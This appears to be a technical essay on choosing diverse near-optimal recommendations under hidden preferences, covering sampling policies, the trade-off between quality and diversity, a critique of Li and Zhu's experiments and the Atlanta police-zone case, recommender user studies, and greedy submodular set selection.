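Suppose tastes vary smoothly, with correlations following the kernel exp(−distance²/2h²) and h much longer than the range. Each person's hidden part is then close to a straight line across the range. Some people want more wind power and some want less, and almost nobody's favourite is in the middle. Theorem 2 puts probability ½ on each end.

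The reason is that with straight-line tastes, the width of a list is proportional to the distance between its lowest and highest options. Let F(x) now be the probability that a draw falls at or below position x. The list stretches across x unless all m draws fall on the same side of it, so it does so with probability

$$1-F(x)^m-(1-F(x))^m.$$

This is highest when F(x) = ½. Putting half the probability on each end makes F(x) equal to ½ everywhere between the ends, so no other policy can produce lists with a greater average range.

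Maximising squared distance leads to the same two ends. In the second version of their paper, Li and Zhu criticised the measure for this loss of diversity, but in the current version they find the policy optimal for smooth tastes. The measure they used in the second version, one minus the correlation, would also have led to the two ends when h is long, because it is then nearly proportional to the squared distance.

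*Rougher tastes.* Under the kernel exp(−distance/h), a person's hidden part moves along the range like a random walk. Her favourite can be anywhere, although the highest point of a random walk is more often near one of its ends than near the middle. Li and Zhu find that the best policy covers the whole range and puts more weight near the ends. For m = 2 and h much longer than the range, its density is proportional to

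$$(q^2-a^2)^{-3/4}.$$

The density 90% of the way from the centre to either end is 0.19^(−3/4), or about 3.5, times the density at the centre. About half of all draws fall closer to an end than that, compared with a tenth under the uniform policy.

We can check this by applying the condition to this density. When h is long, the width of a pair is close to √(distance/(πh)), so the condition requires the average square root of the distance to another draw to be the same from every point. With q = 1, this average is 0.847 from both the centre and the ends. Under the uniform policy, it is 0.667 from the centre and 0.943 from the ends, so moving probability outwards would help.

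An adviser often won't know how smooth tastes are. The table gives the gain from two draws under each policy, as a share of the highest possible gain for that kind of taste. The column for unrelated tastes assumes 1,000 evenly spaced plans.

| Policy | Unrelated tastes | Rough tastes | Smooth tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 89% | 67% |
| Half on each end | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Whole range, weighted towards the ends | 98% | 100% | 91% |

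The uniform policy loses a third of the gain if tastes are smooth, and recommending only the two ends loses half if tastes are unrelated. Covering the range with extra weight near the ends never loses more than 9%, so it is the safest of the three policies here.

### Random searches that are not uniform

Most methods for finding near-optimal energy systems don't draw uniformly either. As *G-ORACLE* explains, they solve the cost-limited model repeatedly, each time finding the near-optimal system furthest in some direction, such as the one with the most solar power or the least storage. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) describes a version that chooses the directions at random. Every system this version returns still lies on the boundary of the near-optimal set.

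*ORACLE* (2025) argues that such methods rarely guarantee coverage, diversity or an unbiased distribution of alternatives. In a large model of the Swiss energy system, it found that existing methods left significant parts of the near-optimal set unexplored. Its method is designed to approximate the whole set.

Whether the missing systems matter depends on people's tastes. Searching in a random direction finds the favourite of an imagined person whose hidden part is a straight line in that direction. A single range has only two directions, and choosing between them at random is the best policy for smooth tastes. Boundary searches therefore suit people who want as much or as little of something as the budget allows, but they serve people badly if their ideal is a moderate amount of both wind power and storage. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* also generates systems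 in the interior of the set, which provides for such people.

### What to count as one option

So far, we have taken the list of options as given. But a uniform draw is undefined without a list, and the adviser often has several lists to choose from.

Suppose an optimisation program finds 100 near-optimal plans for a bus network. Ninety extend the existing routes and ten replace them with a grid. If the adviser draws five plans independently and uniformly from the 100, the probability that none of them is a grid plan is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If each draw instead chooses uniformly between the two kinds of network and then picks a plan of that kind, the probability falls to 0.5⁵ = 0.03.

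Li and Zhu's theorem favours the second policy when only the kind matters to the hidden part. They consider the kernel

$$\kappa(a,a')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ and } a' \text{ belong to the same category},\\ \rho & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where ρ is below 1. Options in the same category then have identical hidden parts, and every pair from different categories has the same correlation. The categories are exchangeable, although the options are not. The best policy gives each category the same probability, no matter how many options it contains, and can divide that probability within the category in any way.

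The answer changes if people care about every detail of a plan. The table compares the two policies for five draws and gives the gain in units of σ. In the middle column, only the kind of network matters, and opinions of the two kinds are unrelated. In the last column, opinions of all 100 plans are unrelated.

| Policy | Only the kind matters | Every plan is different |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over plans | 0.231 | 1.150 |
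| Uniform over kinds | 0.529 | 1.126 |

An adviser who is unsure whether to balance the kinds should do so in this example, because balancing unnecessarily loses 2% of the gain, while failing to balance when necessary loses 56%. The 2% loss arises because the lists repeat the ten grid plans slightly too often. Balancing is riskier when a kind has very few plans. If there were only one grid plan, it would fill half the places on an average list, and balancing would lose more than a fifth of the gain when every plan is different. The adviser can avoid most of that loss by replacing repeats.

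Counting plans also makes the result depend on how much detail the program records. Suppose the extended network needs new buses, and the program starts to list each of that network's plans in ten paint colours. There are now 900 plans for the extended network and still ten for the grid. Five uniform draws miss the grid with probability 0.95, although the networks haven't changed.

A continuous range has the same problem, because drawing uniformly gives different results on different scales. Suppose near-optimal energy systems have between 1 and 100 gigawatt-hours of storage. If the adviser draws uniformly in gigawatt-hours, 9% of the systems it draws have less than 10. If it draws uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step, half do. The better scale is the one where equal steps make a roughly equal difference to the people choosing, and a cost model can't be used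 to determine which scale that is.

When a plan combines many separate decisions, most possible combinations are unremarkable mixtures. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) uses a simplified version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools and three start times, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. Only 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or 1.7%, have no school starting at 7:50. If we ignore transport costs, five uniform draws include such a schedule with probability 0.08. If the adviser first groups the schedules by the number of schools that start at 7:50, from none to ten, and gives each group equal weight, the probability rises to 0.38. Parents who mainly want to avoid early starts would do better with this grouping. For parents who care only about their own child's school, it would make more sense to group schedules by that school's start time.

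These choices matter less when people can search thousands of options. If one schedule in a thousand is of a certain kind, a sample of 3,000 uniform draws has a 95% chance of including at least one. San Francisco's policymakers could also tick a box for a requirement and have the tool generate the best schedules that met it, however rare those were in a random sample. Someone who sees only five plans can't search this way, and whoever draws the five has to decide which differences between plans matter.

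## At what point does more diversity make the outcome worse?

A planner who samples from the near-optimal plans has to decide how much worse than the best plan an option can be. A very strict limit may produce a list of near-copies, while a very loose one fills the list with plans that differ from each other but that nobody wants.

Diversity makes the outcome worse only when it displaces better options. An extra option can't hurt a decision-maker who always picks the best one for her, because she can ignore it. Real people may find a long list overwhelming, though that is a separate problem. But the number of options, m, is usually fixed, so each unusual option replaces one of higher measured quality.

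### Where the gains run out

Let t stand for how widely the adviser spreads the options, μ(t) for their average measured quality and W(t) for their average Gaussian width. By the earlier decomposition, the set value is roughly μ(t) + σW(t). Spreading the options a little further is worthwhile as long as it adds more to σW than it takes from μ. At the turning point, the two amounts are equal:

$$-\mu'(t)=\sigma W'(t).$$

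Suppose the plans lie along a line. The best plan by measured quality is at 0, and a plan at position a is worse by a². The adviser recommends two plans, at −d and d, and the kernel is exp(−distance). The plans are 2d apart, so the correlation between their hidden parts is exp(−2d). By the formula for two options, the pair's gain over the best single plan is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-e^{-2d}}{\pi}}-d^2.$$

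This is exact because both plans have the same measured quality. With σ = 1, the net gain is 0.23 at d = 0.1, peaks at 0.29 when d is about 0.26, falls to 0.20 at d = 0.5 and reaches zero at about d = 0.70. Between 0.26 and 0.70, more diversity lowers the set value, but the pair is still better than the best plan alone. Beyond 0.70, the decision-maker would be better off with the best plan alone.

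For this example, the marginal condition is

$$2d=\frac{\sigma e^{-2d}}{\sqrt{\pi\,(1-e^{-2d})}}.$$

The left side is the rate at which measured quality falls as the plans move apart, and the right side is the rate at which the best hidden part improves. At d = 0.26 and σ = 1, both are about 0.52. At d = 0.5, measured quality falls at a rate of 1, while the best hidden part improves at a rate of only 0.26.

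The table shows how the turning point depends on the decision-maker's tastes. Rough and smooth tastes again follow the kernels exp(−distance) and exp(−distance²/2).

| Tastes | σ | Best d | Net gain at best d | Gain gone at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Rough | 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Rough | 2 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Doubling σ from 1 to 2 increases the best distance by only about 40%, because the loss grows with the square of the distance while each increase in distance adds less benefit from variety. When tastes are smooth, people feel much the same about neighbouring plans, so the adviser has to move the plans further apart and gains less from doing so.

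The best pair does not include the best single plan. If the adviser keeps one plan at the peak and moves only the other, the gain at σ = 1 is at most 0.25. The second plan then has to move twice as far to create the same difference between the two, which quadruples its loss of quality.

### Flat peaks and sharp peaks

In this example, some diversity is worthwhile however small σ is, because quality is flat at its peak and a small step away from the peak lowers it very little. Moving the plans by 0.1 reduces quality by 0.01, and moving them by 0.01 reduces it by 0.0001.

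The benefit shrinks more slowly. For smooth tastes, the correlation between the two plans is exp(−2d²), which is close to 1 − 2d² when d is small. The width is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d^2}{\pi}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;d\approx 0.80\,d.$$

A gain proportional to d is larger than a loss proportional to d² when d is small enough. For rough tastes, the width is about √(2d/π), which is larger than a term proportional to d when d is small enough.

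The answer changes if the peak is sharp, so that measured quality falls by s for each unit of distance from the best plan in either direction. With smooth tastes, moving both plans by d lowers measured quality by s·d, while the gain from diversity is about 0.80σd, so the move helps only if s is below about 0.80σ. When s is above this limit, a bigger move can't help either, because the gain is never more than 0.80σd. If tastes vary over a distance h, as in the kernel exp(−distance²/2h²), the limit is 0.80σ/h.

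Sharp peaks are common in optimisation. In a linear program, where the objective and the limits are all straight-line functions, there is a best solution at a corner of the feasible region. If it is the only best solution, quality falls in proportion to the distance from it in any direction. An adviser who spreads all their recommendations around this solution may do worse than one who recommends it alone.

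Leaving one plan at the peak avoids this problem. If the other plan is a short distance x away, the gain for smooth tastes is about

$$\sigma x\,\Big[\varphi(k)-k\,\big(1-\Phi(k)\big)\Big],\qquad k=\frac{s}{\sigma},$$

where φ and Φ are again the density and distribution function of a standard normal variable. This is always positive, as it must be, since the decision-maker can still take the best plan. But it becomes small quickly. The gain is 0.083σx when s = σ and 0.0085σx when s = 2σ. In the latter case, she picks the second plan only about 2% of the time.

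The shape of the peak affects both where to put the plans and how far apart they should be. In the example with a flat peak, the best pair had one plan on each side, but with a sharp peak, one plan should stay at the top. Two plans a given distance apart have the same average quality whether they straddle a sharp peak or one of them sits on it. Their qualities are more unequal when one sits on the peak, and this raises the set value, as it did for the pairs of houses.

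### More options or stronger hidden tastes

A longer list justifies a wider spread. Suppose the adviser can offer three plans, at −d, 0 and d, with rough tastes, σ = 1 and the flat peak from the first example. The score μ + σW is highest when d is about 0.39, compared with 0.26 for two plans. The middle plan serves people with moderate tastes and keeps the average quality up, so the outer plans can be further from the center.

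The second version of Li and Zhu's paper is inconsistent about how the length of the list, m, affects diversity. In its objective, E_m (the expected best of m unrelated hidden parts, in units of σ) multiplies the diversity term exactly as σ does, and they prove that a larger m never makes the best policy less diverse. But in their simulations, the policies trained for larger m were slightly less diverse. They suggest that a longer list can reach the same hidden benefit with less diversity. That may describe what their neural network learned, but it contradicts their proof about the best policy, which training a network isn't guaranteed to find.

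According to a rule in the same version, doubling σ is roughly equivalent to raising m, the number of options, to its fourth power. The rule comes from the approximation E_m ≈ √(2 log m). Doubling the square root requires multiplying log m by four, and 4 log m = log(m⁴).

This holds only in the limit of enormous lists. The table shows how many unrelated options it takes to double E_m.

| Options now | Options that double E_m | Options by the fourth-power rule |
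|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 81 |
| 5 | about 60 | 625 |
| 10 | about 570 | 10,000 |

For lists short enough for people to look through, adding options has a much larger effect than the rule implies. Going from two options to five has as much effect as doubling σ. The rule can also overstate the effect of adding options. If the hidden part depends on a single taste, adding more options to two opposed ones doesn't increase the width, so lengthening the list can't match the effect of doubling σ. The current version of the paper omits the rule.

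### What happens if sigma is wrong

An adviser can choose how many options to offer but not σ, which is a property of the decision-maker. Li and Zhu say that σ is usually unknown in practice and that people who know the field have to set it. It is therefore worth checking how much a bad guess worsens the outcome.

In the earlier example of the pair of plans with rough tastes, suppose the true σ is 1. The adviser chooses the distance that would be best if its belief about σ were correct.

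| Believed σ | Distance d chosen | Actual net gain | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.74 | −0.05 | none |

Misjudging σ by a factor of two hardly matters. With larger errors, it is much safer to guess too low. An adviser who underestimates σ tenfold still gets two thirds of the gain, while one who overestimates it tenfold leaves the decision-maker slightly worse off than with the best single plan. The first small differences between options bring most of the benefit, and the losses grow fastest when diversity is far from its optimal level.

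Past choices can narrow the range of plausible values for σ, the strength of hidden tastes. If someone chooses between two unrelated options that differ by one point in measured quality, she prefers the lower-scoring one with probability Φ(−1/(σ√2)). If people choose the lower-scoring option 30% of the time, σ is about 1.35 points. If they almost never choose it, hidden tastes are weak and the adviser should stay close to the measured optimum.

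### The illustration with a uniform policy

Li and Zhu show the turning point with an example in which the adviser draws 20 options uniformly from the near-optimal set. The options lie along a line, measured quality is a bell-shaped curve peaking at 0.5, and the hidden part comes from a Gaussian process. As ε grows, the set includes more varied options, and regret falls at first because the decision-maker is more likely to find something she likes. Regret starts to rise again once ε exceeds about 0.24 in the second version of the paper, or about 0.16 in the current version.

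Neither number can be relied on for other problems. In the example with two plans, the quality given up at the best distance is d², which is 0.03 for σ = 0.5, 0.07 for σ = 1 and 0.14 for σ = 2, so the best ε roughly doubles each time σ doubles. At σ = 1, it rises from 0.07 to 0.11 if tastes are smooth instead of rough. The best ε also depends on m, the shape of the quality curve and the arbitrary choice of units. If a planner scores the same plans out of 100 instead of out of 1, the best ε becomes 100 times as large.

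ε is the gap in quality between the best and worst options in the set, so the decision-maker usually gives up less than ε. If quality falls with the square of the distance from the peak, the average option in the set is ε/3 below the best. A uniform policy can therefore use a larger ε than an adviser who places two options at the edges of the set.

### Li and Zhu's simulations

Li and Zhu compared whole methods on three artificial problems. They could calculate the regret because they had generated the hidden part themselves. They repeated each experiment 50 times with lists of 20 options, each time drawing a new hidden function to represent a new decision-maker.

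- In the *one-dimensional problem*, measured quality is a bell-shaped curve on the interval from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.25.
- In the *two-dimensional problem*, options are points in a square, and quality follows the Ackley function, a standard test for optimisation programs with one main peak surrounded by many small ripples.
- In the *knapsack problem*, an option is a selection from ten items with random weights and values. The total weight may not exceed 20, measured quality is the total value, and σ is 10.

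They tested two methods they had designed to maximise the old objective from the paper's second version, which measures diversity by average correlation. One trains a neural network to draw options, and the other searches for them one at a time. The other four methods were an optimiser based only on measured quality, the same optimiser with random noise added, a search that maximises pairwise distances among near-optimal options, and purely random draws. The table gives each method's average regret in the second version, with its measured diversity in brackets. Diversity is √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the hidden parts of two recommended options.

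| Method | One dimension | Two dimensions | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.005 (0.77) | 0.573 (0.88) | not tested |
| One-by-one search | 0.002 (0.67) | 0.695 (0.85) | 0.049 (0.94) |
| Quality only | 0.261 (0.09) | 1.70 (0.00) | 0.696 (0.00) |
| Quality plus noise | 0.159 (0.19) | 1.44 (0.30) | 0.440 (0.52) |
| Pairwise distance | 0.110 (0.77) | 1.41 (0.90) | 0.424 (0.78) |
| Random | 0.215 (0.95) | 2.21 (0.98) | 1.31 (0.62) |

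The optimiser that ignores diversity returns nearly the same option 20 times, and its regret is high in all three problems. Random draws have even higher regret in two of them, although they are the most diverse in the two-dimensional problem. This is what we would expect if regret falls as diversity increases, up to a turning point, and then rises.

Which options provide the diversity matters at least as much as the amount of diversity. In the one-dimensional problem, the neural network and the distance-based search have the same measured diversity, but the distance-based search has about 20 times the regret. It also has far higher regret in two dimensions, at a similar level of diversity.

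Some of these figures don't fit the settings Li and Zhu describe. They give the kernel for the one-dimensional problem as exp(−distance²/2). Two points on the interval are at most 1 apart, so their correlation is at least exp(−½), or 0.61. That means √(1 − ρ) can't exceed 0.63 for any method, but the table has values of 0.77 and 0.95.

The knapsack regrets also look too small. With σ = 10 and a kernel that makes different selections almost unrelated, the best hidden part averages about 19 among 20 random selections and nearly 29 among the few hundred selections that typically fit the weight limit. Random draws should therefore leave a regret of around ten points, not 1.31. Li and Zhu may have rescaled the problems or used different parameters. The ranking of the methods is still informative if they were all tested on the same simulated preferences, but the size of the differences is hard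 to interpret.

Li and Zhu have since changed the objective, but the appendix of the current version describes the knapsack and Atlanta experiments with the same settings as before, including the parameters for the one-by-one search. The table above is evidence about the old objective and can't safely be treated as a test of the new one.

### Police zones in Atlanta

Atlanta last redrew its police zones in 2011. Response times to urgent calls then lengthened because the city's population grew, especially in the north, and the police had trouble recruiting. In their case study, Li and Zhu divide 78 small patrol areas, called beats, among six zones to make the workload as even as possible. They estimated the workload from emergency calls between 2013 and 2017. Each zone must be connected, and a new plan must move fewer than ten beats to a different zone. They set m, the number of plans to recommend,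 at 5, the most that decision-makers in such a project had been willing to look at.

The police department rejected the plan with the most even workload and adopted another in 2019. Its views on the thousands of plans it never saw are unknown, so Li and Zhu simulated its preferences with a Gaussian process, the same kind of model they had used to design the method. They ran the one-by-one search with σ set to 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The search had the lowest regret of all the methods when σ was about 100 or 1,000.

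It's unclear how accurate a guess this required, because the text gives the true σ as 100 and a note to the figure gives it as 10. The method did best with a σ that was correct or ten times too high if the true value was 100, and 10 to 100 times too high if it was 10. Either way, overestimating σ did much less harm than in the example with two plans, where a tenfold overestimate eliminated the whole gain.

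The kernel may explain part of this, because it treats two plans that differ by a single beat as almost unrelated. Moving one beat brings √(1 − ρ) to 0.991, and moving a second raises it only to 0.9998. Further changes add almost no diversity, so even a very large σ does little to push the search toward worse plans. If the police see plans that differ by one beat as nearly identical, the search would have to go much further to find real alternatives, and a wrong σ could worsen the outcome more.

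Sample plans in the appendix show the trade-off. With σ = 1, the five plans were identical. With σ = 10, they differed noticeably, and the workload was only slightly less even. With σ = 50, they differed more, but the workload was clearly less even.

Li and Zhu also point out that one of four randomly generated plans, with σ = 10, closely resembles the plan the department adopted. A list containing that plan would have been useful to the department, but the resemblance is weak evidence for the method. The limit of fewer than ten moves keeps every plan close to the old map, and the department itself had recommended even workloads as the objective. A fair test would measure how often other methods produce a similar plan.

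### Evidence from real users

In simulations, the researcher sets the decision-makers' preferences. Tests with real people are less controlled, and most measure something other than the value of the option a person finally picks.

*Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005), an early and influential study, reordered personalised book recommendations so that each list reflected more of the reader's interests. It analysed about 361,000 ratings and surveyed readers online. Diversification lowered the average accuracy of the recommendations but raised readers' satisfaction with their lists. The improvement was clearest for lists from item-based collaborative filtering, which uses other readers' ratings to find books similar to those a reader has already liked.

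More than 2,100 members of the book-sharing community BookCrossing completed the surveys, according to the University of Freiburg's project website, *Next Generation Recommender Systems*. They preferred lists that covered their whole range of interests to lists on one or two topics. This is good evidence that the most accurate list can have too little diversity. It is only indirect evidence about set value, because readers rated the list as a whole, and a list can look appealing without leading anyone to a better book.

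Recent tests with television series are less favourable to diversity. *FedFlex* (2025) compared two recommendation methods with and without reordering their lists by maximal marginal relevance. Both methods had higher click-through rates (the share of recommended items that users click) without the reordering. Most participants had no clear preference between the lists.

The result provides little evidence of where the turning point lies, because reordering barely changed how diverse the lists were. The average difference between items rose slightly for one method and stayed the same for the other. The share of items or genres covered, another measure of diversity, rose for one method and fell for the other. The reordered lists introduced new genres, but someone with a strong preference for drama still saw mostly drama.

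*Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a similar drop. Click-through rate fell from 65.37% for standard recommendations to 62.07% in a more diverse mode. The paper presents this as evidence against the assumption that diversity always improves the user's experience, which seems fair. But click-through rate is a form of accuracy, which can fall even when the best item on the list gets better, as in the earlier film example. The 3.3-point drop therefore doesn't show that the diverse mode had passed the point where more diversity lowers set value.

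In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a study of online shopping, participants rated single recommendations rather than lists. Each product was an exact match for the item in question, a substitute, a complement or unrelated. The more diverse a recommendation seemed, the less relevant people found it. Their likelihood of buying it also fell with diversity, but less strongly, and the effect was not statistically significant. Substitutes and complements fell between exact matches and unrelated products, and the paper presents them as a way to add variety while keeping recommendations relevant. In terms of the model, this suggests that a moderate distance from the best match does less harm than relevance scores imply. The study doesn't measure the benefit of having several products to choose from.

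An experiment would have to compare at least three levels of diversity, and measure how good the chosen item turned out to be, to find the turning point directly. *FedFlex* and *Beyond Centralization* each compared only two. The best level may also differ from person to person, because a wide spread helps people more when the adviser has measured their tastes poorly. *Beyond Centralization* recommends letting users turn the diverse mode on and off, which would allow for these differences without requiring the adviser to estimate σ for each person.

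## How is a good set found in practice?

An adviser with a model of the decision-maker's tastes can calculate the set value of any list, but there are usually far too many lists to try. With 1,000 options, there are about 8 trillion lists of five and 2.6 × 10²³ lists of ten. In planning problems, there are too many options even to write down. In the Atlanta case, moving exactly nine of the 78 beats to other zones gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ maps, including those with disconnected zones.

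Viappiani and Boutilier timed several methods on a database of 506 options. Finding the exact best list took two days, while a simple rule that adds one option at a time took 0.93 seconds.

### Adding one option at a time

The *greedy algorithm* starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the option that raises the set value most, until the list has m options. With 1,000 options and ten places, it needs about 10,000 evaluations of the set value.

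The greedy algorithm works well because set value is *submodular*, meaning that an option never adds more to a list than it would add to a part of that list. If f(S) is the set value of S, then

$$f(S\cup\{a\})-f(S)\;\ge\; f(T\cup\{a\})-f(T)\qquad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T.$$

To see why, take one decision-maker whose favourite on the list is worth M to her. A new option a adds V(a) − M if that is positive, and otherwise nothing. Adding other options to the list first can only raise M, or leave it unchanged, so a then adds the same amount or less. This is true of every possible decision-maker, so it is also true on average. In the restaurant, the meat dish adds 3.2 to a menu of F1 alone, but only 1.2 to a menu of F1 and the compromise dish, because the compromise dish is already worth 5 to a meat lover.

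Buchbinder and Feldman (2017) prove in *Submodular Functions Maximization Problems* that for functions of this kind, the greedy list achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Let S* be the best list of m options and S_i the greedy list after i choices.

1. Extra options never lower the set value, so S* and S_i together are worth at least f(S*).
2. Start from S_i and add the members of S* one by one. By submodularity, each adds at most what it would have added to S_i directly. So if we add up what each would contribute to S_i separately, the total is at least f(S*) − f(S_i).
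3. S* has m members, so at least one of them would add 1/m of that gap or more. The greedy algorithm takes the option that adds most, so it does at least as well.
4. Each choice therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of the gap:

$$f(S^*)-f(S_{i+1})\le\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\big[f(S^*)-f(S_i)\big].$$

5. After m choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m times the original gap, f(S*) − f(∅). If the empty list has a value of zero or more, the original gap is at most f(S*). Since (1 − 1/m)^m is never above 1/e, the greedy list falls short by at most 37% of f(S*).

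The guarantee is better for short lists, at 75% for two options, 70% for three and 67% for five. According to Buchbinder and Feldman, 1 − 1/e is the best possible ratio for the general problem.

The proof assumes that each step finds the option that adds most. In a problem like Atlanta's, the program has to search for that option and may miss it. If it always finds an option that adds at least 90% as much as the best one, the resulting set still has at least 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%, of the best possible set's value.

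Submodularity also saves computing time, because an option can't add more now than it would have added in an earlier round. So the program can sort the options by their old figures and recalculate from the top, stopping as soon as a recalculated figure exceeds all the old ones below it. Viappiani and Boutilier used this shortcut, called lazy evaluation, in their timings.

### A case where the greedy algorithm errs

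Suppose two types of user are equally likely. Option A is worth 10 to the first type and 0 to the second, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 6 to both. The greedy algorithm takes C first, because C has an expected utility of 6 and the others have 5. It then adds A or B, which raises the set's value to (10 + 6)/2 = 8. But A and B together are worth 10. The best single option, C, isn't in the best pair, and the greedy algorithm can't remove it once it has been chosen.

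If we lower the value of C towards 5, the greedy algorithm still starts with C, and its result falls towards 7.5. This is 75% of the best pair's value, so the guarantee for two options can't be improved.

Viappiani and Boutilier give a similar example with four laptops, taken from Price and Messinger, in which the greedy algorithm reaches a set value of 0.8, while the best pair has a value of 1.0.

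Viappiani and Boutilier also propose *query iteration*, which can replace early choices. It starts with any list and works out which users would pick each option. It then replaces each option with the one that is best on average for those users, and repeats both steps until the list stops changing. From the greedy list of C and A, the first type of user picks A and the second picks C. The best option for the second type is B, so B replaces C, giving the best pair in one step. On the database of 506 options, query iteration took 0.05 seconds.

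If users always pick their favourite, a step of query iteration never lowers the set value, but the method can get stuck. Suppose four types of user are equally likely. X is worth 6 to types 1 and 2, and Y is worth 6 to types 3 and 4. L is worth 9 to types 1 and 3, and R is worth 9 to types 2 and 4. All other values are zero. If the method starts with X and Y, it stays there with a set value of 6, because L and R each average only 4.5 among the users who pick X and among those who pick Y. The best pair is L and R, with a set value of 9, and the greedy algorithm finds it. It is therefore sensible to run the greedy algorithm first and then improve its list by query iteration.

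### Measuring value from a fallback

The 63% guarantee is a percentage, so it depends on where the scale starts. In the example with A, B and C, the greedy algorithm picks C and then A, which gives the user two points less than the best pair. If we subtract 7 from every utility, the algorithm's list and the two-point loss stay the same, but the list is now worth 1 and the best pair is worth 3, so the list reaches only a third of the best value. If we add 1,000 to the original utilities instead, the same list reaches 99.8%.

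To make the percentage meaningful, the adviser can measure value relative to a *fallback*, an option the decision-maker has regardless of what the adviser proposes, such as keeping the current map of police zones. An empty list then has a value of zero, and the guarantee applies to the improvement over the fallback.

The fallback can also change the list. Suppose we subtract 7 from every value and let the user reject every option and get 0. Option C is then worth −1 to both types, so neither would take it and it adds nothing. A and B each add 1.5, so the greedy algorithm picks both.

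The same issue arises when all options have equal measured quality and the adviser maximises Gaussian width (the expected best hidden part, in units of σ). A single option has a width of 0, and an unrelated second option raises it to 0.564. The second option adds more than the first, so width isn't submodular if the empty list counts as zero. If the adviser fixes one option as the starting point, the guarantee applies to the gain from the remaining choices, compared with the best list that includes that option.

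The proof also requires that adding an option never lowers the list's value. Buchbinder and Feldman show how badly the greedy algorithm can do when this condition fails. In their example, a list is worth the number of options on it, unless it includes one particular option, in which case it's worth 2. The greedy algorithm picks that option first, because it's worth 2 alone and any other option is worth 1. The list's value then stays at 2 however many options the algorithm adds. Adding an option never lowers set value as long as the decision-maker always picks the option that is best for her.

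### Choosing a list or drawing from a policy

So far, the adviser has chosen each option with the rest of the list in mind, but independent draws from a recommendation policy, as in Li and Zhu's model, can produce duplicates. For the two perfectly opposed options discussed earlier, with σ = 1, two draws gain 0.399, half the 0.798 gained by listing both options. Even five draws gain slightly less than listing both, because they include both options only 94% of the time.

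The best fixed list is never worse than the best policy, because a policy's set value is an average over the lists it can produce, and at least one of those lists must be as good as the average. In the example with A, B and C, the best policy for two independent draws puts 40% on A, 40% on B and 20% on C. Its set value is 7.6, compared with 8 for the greedy list and 10 for the best pair. Including C, the compromise option, helps here by lowering the chance of drawing A twice or B twice.

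In a very large problem, exact repeats are rare, but two draws can still be nearly the same. Suppose a policy draws evenly from ten kinds of plan, each with thousands of variants, and the hidden part of the user's preferences depends only on the kind. Five draws include at least two plans of the same kind 70% of the time. If the user's opinions of different kinds are unrelated, the five draws gain 1.03σ on average, 11% less than the 1.16σ from five plans of different kinds.

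Li and Zhu still use a policy, partly because a trained program can keep producing new lists when there are too many plans to enumerate. Independent draws also simplify the mathematics, because the adviser optimises one probability distribution instead of a joint distribution over whole lists. Li and Zhu describe this as a tractable and scalable class of methods, but don't claim that independent draws are the best way to make a list.

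These reasons support using a policy to generate candidates, but the decision-maker doesn't have to see the raw draws. In the example with ten kinds of plan, the adviser could draw 30 plans and choose five of different kinds, which recovers the lost 11%. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that works this way to advise people on how to overturn an automated decision, such as a refused loan. The program generates a pool of action plans that would succeed, then picks a small set, typically two to four, that maximises the expected utility of the user's choice. The set can only be as good as the pool, and it can't include a kind of plan that the generator never produces.

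### Li and Zhu's two procedures

Both of Li and Zhu's procedures try to maximise a policy's score, μ + σW (average measured quality plus σ times average width).

The first trains a neural network to act as the policy. The network receives random numbers as input and turns them into an option, so new random numbers give a new option. Training repeats three steps:

1. Generate a batch of lists, each with m options.
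2. Estimate the policy's score from these lists, simulating many decision-makers to find the average width.
3. Adjust the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the estimate.

The last step works because the randomness comes from the input and doesn't depend on the weights. The program can hold the random numbers fixed and calculate how a small change in the weights would change each option and therefore the score. In the experiments, the network had two hidden layers of 1,000 nodes each, and training took 500 rounds.

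This procedure suits options that can change gradually, such as points in a square. A program can't move part of a police beat to another zone or put 3% of an item into a knapsack, so Li and Zhu designed a second procedure for discrete problems like these. It keeps a *rolling buffer*, a list of the latest N options it has found, and uses this list as the policy.

1. Fill the buffer by searching N times for the option with the highest measured quality, adding random noise each time so that the results vary.
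2. Draw many background lists of m − 1 options from the buffer.
3. For a candidate a, calculate ψ(a), the average width of these lists after a joins them.
4. Find the option with the highest value of Y(a) + σψ(a) plus a little noise.
5. Put this option in the buffer, discard the oldest one and return to step 2.

Li and Zhu used a buffer of 50 options and 1,000 rounds. Unlike the greedy algorithm, this search can undo early mistakes, because every option eventually leaves the buffer and returns only if the search finds it again. Their final list was the last m options in the buffer instead of a random draw from it. The search chose each of these given the options before it, so in practice the list is closer to a chosen set than to independent draws.

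The formula in step 4 seems to give variety too little weight. When a new option replaces one of the m on a list, the average measured quality changes by only 1/m of the difference between the two options, but the width changes by the full amount. To maximise the score, the search should therefore use Y(a) + mσψ(a). This also follows from a derivative in Li and Zhu's proof, which includes the factor m. As printed, the rule finds the best policy for a σ that is m times too small.

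For example, suppose m = 2, σ = 1, and one of two unrelated options is 0.4 points better in measured quality. The policy with the highest score draws the weaker option 32% of the time, but the rule as printed settles at 15%. An adviser can correct this by entering m times the σ it believes is correct.

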